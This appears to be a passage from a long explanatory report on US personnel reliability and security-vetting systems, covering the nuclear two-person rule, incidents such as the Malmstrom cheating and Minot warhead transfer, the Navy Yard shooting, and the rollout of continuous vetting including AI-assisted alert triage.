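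The Energy Department is also more lenient about past hallucinogen use. It excludes people who have used a hallucinogen in the past five years or who have had a flashback from earlier use, while the Defense Department excludes anyone who has ever used one. Someone who tried LSD more than five years ago could therefore work on a warhead at an Energy Department laboratory but could not load the same warhead onto a bomber.

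More frequent examination has not obviously produced more removals for cause. *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, a report on one of the predecessor programs from 1992 to 2000, found that doubts about loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally caused fewer than 5 percent of each year's removals. Most people left because they retired, their paperwork was late or their job changed. The 5 percent is a share of removals rather than participants, so it can't be compared with the military's decertification rates, which don't count people who moved to another job. The Energy Department's workers were also mostly civilian specialists, with far fewer 19-year-olds than in a guard force.

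### Cheating, drugs and anthrax

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly test on launch procedures. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into drug possession by officers at several bases. Some officers had shared answers by text message, and others had known and said nothing. By the end of the month 92 were under suspicion, about half the launch officers at the base, and the Air Force took them off duty. In March it removed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned.

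Most of the officers were competent. When the Air Force retested nearly all its launch officers that January, about 95 percent passed. The passing score was 90 percent, but commanders used the results to decide promotions, so officers believed they needed a perfect score. Every suspect had been certified partly for integrity. The program relies on honest people to notice a dishonest colleague, but cheating was so common at Malmstrom that honest people were rare. The officials who monitored the crews also wanted high scores.

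In 2016 the Air Force began investigating LSD use among airmen from the force that guarded the Minuteman missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. It disciplined 14 of them, and courts-martial convicted six of using or distributing the drug, according to records that the Associated Press published in 2018. The airmen said they had taken it off duty. One use of LSD permanently disqualifies a person, but the military had dropped the drug from its routine urine tests in 2006 because so few people tested positive. Commanders therefore had to rely on users to report themselves or each other. Investigators broke up the ring after one of its members was careless on social media.

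Bruce Ivins was an Army microbiologist who studied anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. After the attacks, the Army set up a reliability program for people who work with dangerous germs, modeled on the nuclear one. Ivins worked under it and kept his access to the secure laboratories until late 2007, after the FBI had searched his home.

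In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, who had a court's permission to read Ivins's medical files, concluded that his history of mental illness and criminal behavior should have disqualified him long before the attacks. The Army could have found much of that history in his records if anyone had followed up. Whether or not he sent the letters, the biological program should not have certified him. Its officials had rules that covered his case and the right to see his records, but he was a well-liked colleague with decades of productive work behind him, which made it easier for them not to check his records.

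Besides discipline, the Air Force responded to Malmstrom with the Force Improvement Program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Getting Philosophical* reports that under the program, the command responsible for the missiles and bombers had added 1,100 airmen and planned to spend another $500 million. The command also changed how it assessed launch officers. The magazine's *This Time It Will Work* cites a congresswoman's count of 24 earlier reports in nine years on trouble in the nuclear forces. A Pentagon official said previous efforts failed because of a "checking the box" mentality, with each fault corrected in isolation. The magazine also reported that a later review, ordered by the command itself, found the changes mostly successful and morale much better.

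### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering, who had served in the Air Force for about 21 years and flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, began training as a missile launch officer in 1973. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and then moved to discharge him. In 1975 a board of officers found that he had failed to show acceptable leadership. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was lawful, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being.

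The argument for the Air Force's position is that the launch system is supposed to turn an authentic order into a launch within minutes, because an enemy who expects crews to hesitate may not be deterred. Officers in an underground capsule can check that a coded message is authentic but can't find out why it was sent, so an officer who refused the order on their own judgment would be close to guessing. Military law supports this view by presuming that orders are lawful, although it requires people to refuse plainly illegal ones.

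Hering's supporters can answer that this only shows that someone else must do the judging. The President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and senior officers can advise against an order but cannot formally veto it. No certifying official reads a president's medical records or interviews a president about the duty. Hering was asking about the one person in the chain whom nobody screens. The people who might have noticed this gap were chosen partly for their willingness not to raise it.

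The PRP's criteria include sound judgment, personal integrity, allegiance to the country and a positive attitude toward nuclear duty. These qualities are compatible in most of the work. A technician with good judgment stops when a bolt looks wrong, and a guard with good judgment challenges a stranger in uniform. The qualities conflict only over whether to carry out an authentic launch order, and the Air Force resolved that conflict in favor of obedience. Judgment in the PRP therefore means judgment about how to do the job. Selecting launch crews for this is defensible, but certification is no evidence that a person would refuse an unlawful order. If anything, it is weak evidence that they would not refuse, because people who doubt that they could launch have reason to leave the program or keep quiet.

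### When honesty costs someone the job

The program relies on people to report their own depression, marital trouble and medication to officials who can take them off duty. Critics argue that this discourages people from seeing a doctor. A launch officer who can't sleep can tell the clinic and lose weeks of duty, or stay silent and work the next alert shift tired. If enough people stay silent, a strict rule leaves more impaired people on duty than a lenient one would. People in the program also have more to lose than other clearance holders, because they risk their certification as well as their clearance.

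The services have tried to make people less reluctant to report problems while keeping the power to remove them. Under Defense Department policy, decertification is not a punishment and can't be the basis for one. The Department of the Air Force also bars commanders from using the program as a quality control tool by removing people simply to avoid risk. Doctors can describe a problem in general terms rather than give commanders a full diagnosis, provided the commander learns how it affects the person's duty. A victim of sexual assault who chooses a confidential report can be suspended on medical advice without the commander learning why. Services and local commanders can no longer add their own requirements to the Defense Department's. Airmen had faced different standards at different bases, and the Air Force rewrote its manual partly to end such additions.

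Suspension is probably the most useful of these measures, because a commander can take someone off duty for a bad month and then put them back. But the commander has to tell the person's supervisor what the problem is, and crewmates have to cover the missed shifts. In the Air Force, anyone whose trouble lasts more than a year faces decertification, which stays on their record even if they recover.

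## How the two-person rule works and when it fails

The two-person rule limits the harm when a commander certifies the wrong person under the Personnel Reliability Program or a reliable technician misreads a checklist. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon or with certain components. Both must know the safety and security requirements and "be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task being performed".

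If the two-person rule did not require both people to understand the task, it would only require two people to be present. A technician could then disable a safety device in front of a clerk who did not know what the device did.

The U.S. Air Force (2020) calls its version the two-person concept. Team members must be certified under the reliability program, trained in nuclear safety and assigned to the task. They must step in at once to stop a wrong act, and report it. A 2013 Air Force instruction, quoted on the reference website President and the Bomb (*USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*), was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform such an act. The 2020 instruction aims only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

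### No-lone zones

A no-lone zone is an area where people must follow the two-person rule because it contains a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. The Air Force marks these zones at their internal entrances but forbids signs on the outside, presumably because a sign would help an intruder.

A violation occurs when someone alone in the zone has had enough time, and been close enough, to tamper with or damage a weapon, so losing sight of a colleague briefly isn't always a violation. For example, someone can use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives them no access to a weapon and the others keep track of them. A visitor who doesn't qualify for a team needs an escort of two people who do. The guard at the entrance can't count as the partner of someone inside.

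The Air Force also excludes some people because of what they know. Anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of Energy Department weapons data on ways to defeat a weapon's protection against unauthorized use, can't join a team with access to a weapon. A partner without that knowledge might watch such a person closely and still not recognize a wrong act.

Commanders can depart from the rule in an emergency, and some weapons have their own exceptions. A single-seat aircraft carrying nuclear weapons has no second person on board, so safety depends more heavily on vetting the pilot, and the Air Force bars pilots with interim certification from flying it.

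### A missile launch crew

Minuteman III missiles stand in underground silos, and crews of two officers control them from launch centers some miles away. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centers. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) and other public sources describe the main steps of a launch:

1. A coded order arrives. Both officers must authenticate it against sealed materials that they keep in a locked container.
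2. The crew sends a command that enables the missiles. This takes a code, which by most public accounts reaches the crew as part of the order.
3. The officers give the launch command together. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, this means turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn within the short time allowed.
4. That command counts as one vote. A crew in another launch center authenticates the same order and sends a second vote, and the missiles launch.

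If only one vote arrives, a timer of at least 30 minutes starts. The delay gives other crews time to notice the command and cancel it, and a crew that sees an unauthorized command must begin canceling it immediately. The system accepts a single vote because an attack might leave only one launch center working. An unauthorized launch would therefore require the code and either four officers in two places or two officers and at least half an hour in which no other crew responded.

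At least two launch centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one can, its crew may keep only the blocking code in its control panel, except at an advanced state of readiness.

One officer at a time may sleep on duty, so the rule doesn't always provide two alert people. While one sleeps, locks and numbered seals protect the equipment, and the crew inspects the seals at every changeover. Both officers must be awake if a seal is in doubt, if the container of authentication materials is open, if the blast door is unsecured, or if almost anyone else is in the room.

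The Air Force also guards against untrustworthy pairs through split-handling, which divides the launch function among separate components so that no two-person team has access to all of it. The teams that carry and install codes never hold a combination that would let them launch a missile.

The two-person rule does not apply to the President's authority to order a launch. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the secretary of defense to certify that any order to use nuclear weapons first is valid, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Supporters of the present arrangement fear delay, and some argue that Congress can't give a subordinate a veto over the commander in chief. The proposal avoids much of the delay problem by exempting retaliation, where minutes matter most.

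### The arithmetic of a second person

Under the two-person rule, a spy, a blackmailed officer and a technician who believes a war has started all face the same obstacle, a colleague who can see what they are doing. Vetting makes each person less likely to betray the trust placed in them, and the rule means that a betrayal usually requires both people.

Suppose each person would take part in a betrayal with probability p. If their decisions are independent, the probability that both would is p². If p is one in a thousand, p² is one in a million.

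People who work together are rarely independent. Let r be the correlation between them, from 0 for independent people to 1 for people who always act alike. Score each person 1 for betrayal and 0 otherwise. The correlation is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of one of them. The covariance is the probability that both betray minus p², and the variance is p(1−p). Rearranging gives:

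P(both betray) = p² + r·p(1−p)

For p = 0.001 and r = 0.05, this is 0.000001 + 0.00004995, or about 51 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for independent people.

| Correlation r | Both betray, p = 0.001 | Compared with independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 0.05 | 1 in 19,600 | 51 times |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 | 201 times |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |

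These values are illustrative, since betrayal is too rare for anyone to estimate r directly. At r = 0.05 the pair is still about 20 times safer than one person alone, so the second person is worth having, but the gain is much smaller than the factor of 1,000 implied by p².

Better vetting also helps less than it would if the risk were p². If it cut p to one in ten thousand and r stayed the same, the risk from the pair would fall about tenfold, not a hundredfold. Once p is small, reducing the correlation matters as much as reducing p.

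Correlation can come from several places:

- **Shared culture.** People with the same training and grievances tend to excuse the same things. At Malmstrom, where launch officers cheated on tests, colleagues who knew said nothing.
- **Rank.** A junior airman may see a superior skip a step and assume that the superior has a reason.
- **Friendship.** People who like each other are slower to suspect or report each other.
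- **Habit.** After a hundred uneventful shifts, one partner may sign for what the other has done without looking.
- **Recruitment as a pair.** Someone who plans a betrayal has every reason to win over the person assigned to watch.

Recruitment is the hardest to treat as a fixed number, because r then depends on how much effort the first person puts into it. Changing partners often or at short notice makes recruiting more difficult.

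The formula also counts only joint betrayals, but a lone betrayer succeeds if an honest partner misses the act. If partners miss 5 percent of wrong acts, this adds about 95 in a million to the earlier example, nearly twice the risk from collusion. Inattention can therefore matter more than collusion. The best-known failure of nuclear checks in recent decades involved no betrayal.

### Six warheads at Minot

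In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot removed the nuclear warheads. B-52 bombers then carried the missiles in sets of six, each set mounted on a pylon under one wing.

The movement plan for August 30 listed two pylons. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by a panel of outside advisers for the Defense Department, staff at Minot replaced one of them with a pylon whose parts were closer to expiring. They changed the plan but not the crews' daily work documents. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its six warheads.

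Four groups then had a duty to check what was in the missiles:

1. The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, was supposed to verify every weapon inside before anyone did anything else. This should have taken about 45 minutes. It did not check properly and missed the warheads.
2. The convoy crew was supposed to check the missiles before towing them. It was already connecting the trailer while the breakout crew was at work, a shortcut that had become normal.
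3. The crew chief at the aircraft accepted the load without the required check.
4. The bomber's crew was supposed to examine every missile on both pylons, and did not.

Warning signs could have helped, because a missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without. Crews had once put placards on several sides of a harmless pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 crews at Minot used a single sheet of paper. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force, found that the loading crew's checklist also no longer included the step for confirming that each missile was in a safe state.

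The bomber flew more than 1,400 miles without its pilots knowing that it carried six warheads, each about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It then stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. A convoy crew there finally followed the procedure and found the warheads. In the hearing record *Air Force Nuclear Security*, Senator Carl Levin said that nobody had missed them for over 36 hours (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2008).

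The two-person rule gave little protection because people apply it only where they believe there is a nuclear weapon. Nobody at the aircraft thought there was one, so nobody treated the area as a no-lone zone.

The Defense Science Board attributed the four failures to the belief that no warheads were involved and to confusion about the word "verify", which some crews did not take to mean a physical check. These causes imply that the failures were correlated, as would each crew trusting the one before. If each crew had independently missed the warheads one time in ten, all four would have missed them one time in ten thousand. But the crews shared a false belief and lax habits, so one crew's mistake made the next crew's much more likely.

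The Air Force removed seven leaders, including the commander of a wing, and temporarily decertified 90 people. Its generals told the senators that the causes were poor leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. The Defense Science Board saw a decline in attention to nuclear work over more than a decade, and the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed in 2008, reported that investigations had revealed a serious erosion of expertise and discipline. A wider decline is the better explanation, since the board found the same confusion when it talked to other crews.

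The board recommended that crews sign a formal document and check serial numbers at every handover, as crews who handled warheads for land-based missiles still did. It also recommended storing live weapons and harmless ones in separate buildings. Having to read the serial number off the weapon makes a crew less dependent on what the previous crew believed.

### Sagan's argument against adding checks

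Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that extra safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. His 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* describes a B-52 that circled near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. On January 21, 1968, the plane caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have destroyed both the radar and the plane. Losing both would have looked like a Soviet attack, so the backup had added a new way to cause a false alarm.

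In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear facilities, Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. An added component can cause a failure that defeats the others, as when a new guard turns out to be working for thieves. People can also shirk because each expects someone else to catch the problem. An organization that feels safer may also take more risks, such as working faster.

The risk from adding a guard depends on whether a betrayal needs every guard or only one. If each guard has a one in a thousand chance of being a traitor, and one traitor is enough to give thieves the patrol schedule, then ten guards carry a risk of about 1 percent and a hundred carry almost 10 percent. The two-person rule avoids this problem when a harmful act needs both people, but when one person can do the harm alone, the rule doesn't help and the second person adds to the risk. The Defense Department's manual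 reflects this by requiring two people for each operation while limiting the total number to the minimum the work needs.

Sagan's main opponents, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations with unusually good safety records. They had found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers ran safely with overlapping checks because people trained constantly and could challenge a superior who made a mistake. La Porte also complained that Sagan had attacked a more optimistic theory than the one they held. In their view, redundancy fails when an organization neglects it, and the remedy is better training and a culture in which people report mistakes.

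No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion. Defenders can also cite this record, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out near misses such as Thule and would look the same if the system had been lucky rather than safe.

The Minot incident partly supports both sides. Overlapping checks failed together, and crews had cut corners to save time, though there is no evidence that they did so because they counted on later checks. But a fifth check, by people at another base, found the warheads. Sagan's argument is strongest against adding more checks of the same kind by people with the same habits. The Defense Science Board later recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists.

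### The NSA's system administrators

In June 2013, soon after the Snowden leak, NSA director Keith Alexander announced that the agency would extend a two-person rule to its system administrators. A second authorized person would have to take part when someone entered a server room or copied data from a secure network onto a portable device.

The two-person rule is easier to enforce for nuclear weapons than for computer administrators. A missile technician performs a fixed sequence of steps that a partner knows by heart. An administrator may type hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a partner would have to understand each one to notice that a routine backup was also copying files the administrator had no reason to touch. The rule also covers only some ways of removing secrets. An agency can require two people to copy a million files to a drive, but one person can still memorize a document,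 photograph a screen or carry out a printed page.

There is little public information about how well the NSA's two-person controls work. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had introduced them at its data centers and machine rooms but did not consistently lock the server racks inside. The NSA has published no figures on how often a second person stopped an improper copy. Such figures would still not measure deterrence, which is the main benefit if there is one, because an administrator who decides not to try leaves no record.

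## How continuous vetting works

Under the old system, investigators rechecked people about every five years for a Top Secret clearance and every ten for a Secret one. Between checks, they learned of problems only if the clearance holder or someone else reported them. If an arrest happened at a random point in a ten-year interval and no one reported it, investigators would find it five years later, on average. Many arrests took longer to find because investigators fell behind. Their inventory of unfinished cases peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, according to *Overbaugh Written Statement* (Overbaugh, 2026), the DCSA acting director's testimony to Congress.

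### The Navy Yard shooting

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a computer technician employed by a Navy subcontractor, used his valid pass to enter a headquarters building at the Washington Navy Yard. He shot twelve people dead before police killed him. The Navy had granted him a Secret clearance in 2008, when he was a reservist, so his next check wasn't due until about 2018. Reviews by the Navy, the Defense Department and the White House found a series of warnings:

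- **Seattle, 2004.** Police arrested him for shooting out the tires of a construction worker's car. He left the arrest off his questionnaire. An investigator learned of it from FBI records, but the report that went to the adjudicator said only that he had deflated the tires.
- **Georgia, 2008, and Texas, 2010.** Police arrested him for disorderly conduct, and later for firing a gun through his ceiling into the apartment above. Neither arrest led anyone to reopen his clearance.
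- **Rhode Island, August 2013.** He told police in Newport that people were using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his hotel room. The police informed the naval station there. His employer withdrew his access for two days, then restored it without telling the government why.

The Navy's investigators concluded that he would have lost his access if the people who knew about his behavior had reported it. The Defense Department's reviewers recommended automated record checks for as long as a person holds a clearance.

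Automated checks would have solved only part of the problem. They would probably have found the Texas arrest three years before the shooting. They would have missed the most alarming warning, the Newport episode less than six weeks before the shooting, because police made no arrest and no court opened a case. The Seattle arrest shows a different weakness, since the investigator had found the right record but the adjudicator never learned that it involved a gun.

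### The stages of Trusted Workforce 2.0

The Performance Accountability Council started Trusted Workforce 2.0 in 2018 to reform federal vetting. It planned to finish by the end of September 2026, but the deadline is now the end of September 2028. In May 2025 GAO found that agencies had only partly carried out most of the reforms.

The Performance Accountability Council describes continuous vetting as a combination of automated record checks, information that each agency holds about its own staff, and investigative steps that a date or an event triggers. Agencies are introducing it in three stages:

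| Stage | What it adds | Who has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | A limited set of automated checks | A minority of the public trust staff in the program |
| 1.5 | More sources of data | People in national security positions and most public trust staff in the program |
| 2.0 | The full model, with monitoring matched to the risk of the job | Nobody yet; expected in fiscal year 2028 |

Stage 2.0 depends on a new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which is years late. Meanwhile, the checks run on older systems. Overbaugh listed real-time vetting among the things NBIS would make possible, so "continuous" overstates what the older systems can do.

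A reinvestigation for Top Secret included interviews, as the first investigation did. Automated checks are far more frequent but don't involve talking to anyone. A neighbor might once have told an investigator that an employee had become bitter or was drinking heavily at home. Under continuous vetting, investigators would normally hear of this only after something else had triggered an alert.

### One alert, step by step

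Suppose Dana, an engineer with a Secret clearance at a defense contractor, is on vacation in Arizona when police arrest her for drunk driving.

1. **Collection.** The system draws on records of crime, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial transactions and credit, on public records such as bankruptcies, and on other agencies' clearance files. The Arizona police send Dana's fingerprints to the FBI.
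2. **Matching.** Software has to establish that the record is hers. Fingerprints make this nearly certain. For an unpaid debt, it would have to compare names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers, and two people with similar details can be confused.
3. **Triage.** DCSA ranks the alert by seriousness and checks whether Dana or her employer has already reported the arrest.
4. **Validation.** An analyst confirms that the record belongs to her and bears on one of the thirteen adjudicative guidelines, in this case the one on alcohol. Otherwise the alert goes no further.
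5. **Request.** DCSA can ask her company's security officer to get an explanation and court papers from her. She had a duty to report the arrest herself, so silence would raise a separate concern about her honesty.
6. **Investigation.** If the papers don't settle the matter, an investigator looks into that issue alone, for instance by reading the police report and interviewing Dana.
7. **Decision.** An adjudicator weighs the arrest with everything else in her file. Dana may keep her clearance, keep it with a warning or on conditions, or receive a statement of reasons proposing to revoke it. If the alert is serious enough, officials can suspend her access before the investigation ends.

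Some mistakes are not caught until the last step. DOHA, which holds the hearings for contractors' employees, also reviews each statement of reasons before they receive it. Its director said in March 2026 that it had reviewed 1,024 statements in the past year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). That rate, about one in eleven, includes people applying for a first clearance, so it isn't an error rate for alerts.

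### Rap Back and the five-year form

Dana's arrest would reach DCSA fastest through Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and notifies a subscribing agency when police submit the same prints after an arrest. Without it, an agency must repeatedly search criminal records itself, and a search by name can miss someone who gave police a false name. Rap Back doesn't cover incidents in which police take no fingerprints, such as the call Alexis made in Newport.

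DCSA planned to start enrolling contractors' employees in March 2026, beginning with people whose fingerprints it has had on file since May 2018, followed by those with prints at the FBI dating back to June 2010. Employers would pay nothing for either group. Everyone else would probably need new prints, and DCSA was still looking for ways to reduce or remove the cost to companies.

Reinvestigations have ended, but people with clearances still have to update their questionnaire every five years, according to guidance for contractors that DCSA (2026) issued in May. The form can reveal things that no database records, such as a new partner with relatives abroad or recent drug use, if people answer honestly. DCSA initially offered the new version of the form to 2,500 users.

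The Energy Department has gone further and now reinvestigates people only when continuous vetting turns up something questionable, rather than on a schedule.

### The system in mid-2026

| | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole vetted workforce in continuous vetting | 72% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Share of public trust staff in continuous vetting | 27% | 34% | 35% | 54% |
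| Periodic reinvestigations scheduled | 1,364 | 337 | 100 | 73 |

These figures come from the Performance Accountability Council. The 22 percent outside the system are mainly people in public trust and low-risk jobs, since agencies enrolled national security staff first. The council had wanted all public trust staff in the system by September 2025. It now expects to include most of them by the end of 2026, open the system to low-risk staff by September 2027, and cover everyone a year later. Some of the improvement may come from agencies updating their totals of public trust staff after cuts to the federal workforce, since a smaller total would raise the percentage without enrolling anyone.

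Reinvestigations fell faster, from 7,716 scheduled in the first three months of 2025 to 73 in April to June 2026. The drop shows how completely the government has abandoned periodic reinvestigation, but not how well continuous vetting works. The council rated progress on risk management "Poor", meaning significantly short of targets or milestones, and progress on the reform's other three goals "Fair". It welcomed the new types of investigation but said that delays in improving continuous vetting limited its effectiveness.

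The old reinvestigations followed a predictable schedule, but alerts can arrive at any time, and some need an investigator. Pending follow-up investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in that quarter. DCSA's total inventory rose from 98,000 cases to more than 152,000 over the first half of 2026, and the additional follow-ups account for about a third of the increase. Most of the rest came from requests by the military and other agencies. The council warned that a larger inventory could slow investigations of new applicants.

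### Counting alerts

Alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in April to June 2025, according to GAO. Over the same period, agencies enrolled more people and the system checked more sources, so the increase doesn't show that clearance holders are behaving worse.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reports many more alerts than DCSA. It told an advisory committee in September 2026 that it had handled more than 500,000 in the previous quarter (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The average review took 13 days. DHS rated 92 percent of the alerts low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. The department has roughly 260,000 employees, so it was receiving about two alerts per employee in three months. DHS must be counting differently from DCSA, perhaps by including routine notices that DCSA's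 figures leave out. Even so, DHS rated about 10,000 alerts high risk in one quarter.

An alert is most useful when it contains something nobody had reported. The council counts these alerts separately from those about matters already reported, and it says the system continues to produce new, actionable information. It publishes the split only as a bar chart without exact numbers. It also doesn't publish how many alerts end in a suspended or revoked clearance, which would show how often the new information changed a decision.

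GAO found 86 percent of the continuous vetting figures it checked inaccurate or incomplete, a worse result than for investigations or adjudications. The same check found errors in agencies' counts of clearance holders. GAO expected to publish two reviews of continuous vetting in fall 2026, one covering the intelligence agencies and the other the whole executive branch.

### The late computer system

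The Defense Department began building NBIS in 2016, after the theft of vetting files from the Office of Personnel Management, and planned to finish in 2019. According to GAO's February 2026 testimony, the department spent $2.4 billion through fiscal year 2024, about $1.1 billion on NBIS and $1.3 billion on keeping the older systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. DCSA paused the project in early 2024 and then chose to modernize the older systems instead of replacing them entirely.

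GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The program has not identified its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the finish, or calculated the risk of missing its dates. Program officials replied that a critical path would misrepresent and constrain work planned in short cycles. That reply is less persuasive because at least 46 percent of the NBIS milestones in the government's reform plan slipped between April 2025 and January 2026. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said that NBIS delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

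Overbaugh accepted much of the criticism. He told Congress that earlier leaders' accounts had been "too rosy" and that weak oversight by the Defense Department had allowed DCSA to fail. The department had dismissed the agency's leaders, and in May 2026 it named a permanent director, Joseph Tonon, who has worked in defense policy and cloud computing. Overbaugh had an interest in blaming his predecessors, but GAO's findings support him on the delays.

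### Monitoring what people do on computers

The record checks in continuous vetting mostly cover a person's life outside work, while a separate practice, user activity monitoring, covers what people do on government computers, especially classified networks. After President Obama's 2011 order on classified networks, national standards issued in 2012 required agencies to monitor user activity on them. A 2014 directive required the monitoring software to be able to log keystrokes, capture the content of email and chat, take screenshots, track a file even if someone renames it, and send an alert when chosen conditions occur.

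Each method has blind spots that follow from where it gets its data.

| Event | Record checks | User activity monitoring | Colleagues, managers or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest in another state | Usually | No | Sometimes |
| Mounting debts | Usually | No | Sometimes |
| Searches for files unrelated to the job | No | Yes, with a suitable alarm | Rarely |
| Photographing a screen with a phone | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
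| Meeting a foreign intelligence officer near home | No | No | Rarely |
| Delusions like those of Alexis | Only after an arrest or similar record | Only if typed on a monitored computer | Often |

Record checks find signs that a person is unreliable or under pressure, while user activity monitoring can catch the misuse that clearances are meant to prevent. However, an alarm may come only after someone has opened the files. Monitoring also depends on knowing what the person's job requires. An analyst who reads about ten countries in a day may be curious, disloyal or covering for a sick colleague, and software without information about the colleague's absence can't distinguish these cases.

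Neither method replaces people who notice and report worrying behavior, and their reports still have to reach someone who acts on them, which did not happen in Jack Teixeira's case. After the Navy Yard shooting, the Defense Department set up a center to gather such reports from across its components. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted a DCSA official named Shappell on the agency's plans to combine its data and compare it with two established threat assessment tools, WAVR-21 for workplace violence and TRAP-18 for terrorism. Both are structured checklists of warning signs, which a trained assessor weighs without simply adding up a score. Shappell said that matching them to existing data would show what information the agency lacks and help it rank the signals it has.

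### Automated decisions and AI triage

One of the two kinds of software now used in vetting applies fixed rules. Under Overbaugh's plan, it would approve some public trust cases automatically and grant more interim Secret clearances. These rules can approve someone whose record raises no concerns, but they leave adverse decisions to people. This protects applicants from refusal by a machine. It also means that any mistake the rules make on their own will be to approve someone who should have been refused, and the government would rely on later checks to find it.

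The other kind is AI that makes or suggests small judgments. DCSA said AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours", DiMolfetta reported in June 2026. That can describe only parts of the work, because full investigations still take two or three months. In its 2026 strategic plan, the agency promises to make gains in speed permanent and to "prove the quality behind them".

Alert triage is an obvious use for AI, since 92 percent of DHS's alerts were low risk and a reviewer spends time on each. The danger is that the software will rank a high-risk alert low and nobody will read it. If it did this to one high-risk alert in a hundred, DHS would miss about 100 of them every quarter. Reviewers who read only the alerts ranked high could not detect these errors.

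An agency can measure how often the software ranks serious alerts too low by having people read a random sample of low-ranked alerts without knowing how the software ranked them. The sample has to be large because serious cases are rare. If 10 of 10,000 low-ranked alerts were serious, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 40 percent chance of including even one. DCSA has not published such a test. Human reviewers working through 100,000 alerts a quarter also make mistakes, so the software's error rate should be compared with theirs, which is also unpublished.

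### Alerts that wait

An open alert can hold up a contractor's employee even if it turns out to be trivial. LaToya Coleman, who directs enterprise security at the contractor MANTECH, told the same advisory committee on September 2, 2026, that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new jobs or programs. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve company security officers in resolving alerts. ClearanceJobs has also asked how many alerts the system generates and how quickly officials resolve them.

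DCSA's Tom Giancoli answered that the agency was collecting more information on how it manages alerts, and that it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. The second point strengthens Coleman's case, because a security officer usually knows how to find an employee. About 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. If even 1 percent had an open alert at one time, more than 9,000 workers would be affected.

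Companies also want to learn what the government knows. In the Navy Yard case, the employer had information that it didn't pass to the government. An agency can likewise receive an alert about an employee and not tell the employer, even though only the employer may be able to keep that person out of a building. Federal News Network reported that companies wanted assurance that agencies weren't withholding such information, while agencies wanted employees to be able to appeal if anyone used it to discipline them or revoke a clearance. A policy on sharing the information had been in development for more than three years by March 2026, when ODNI said the policy was awaiting the director's signature.

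Some people keep their jobs while security concerns about them go unresolved. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a finding that the DHS inspector general reported in September 2026. DHS objected that it was "simply incorrect" to suggest the employees had held national security positions for years "without appropriate vetting". But an agency can vet someone properly, find a problem and then fail to act on it. More frequent record checks would not help in such a case, because officials would already know about the concern.

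### Privacy

Clearance holders agree to the checks when they sign the questionnaire. Critics say this consent is hardly voluntary when refusing would end a career, and that agreeing to repeated checks over decades is much broader than agreeing to a single investigation. Defenders reply that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the government collects much the same records as before but sooner. That is a good answer for arrests and debts, but it works less well for user activity monitoring, which can record a private message sent from an office computer during a lunch break.

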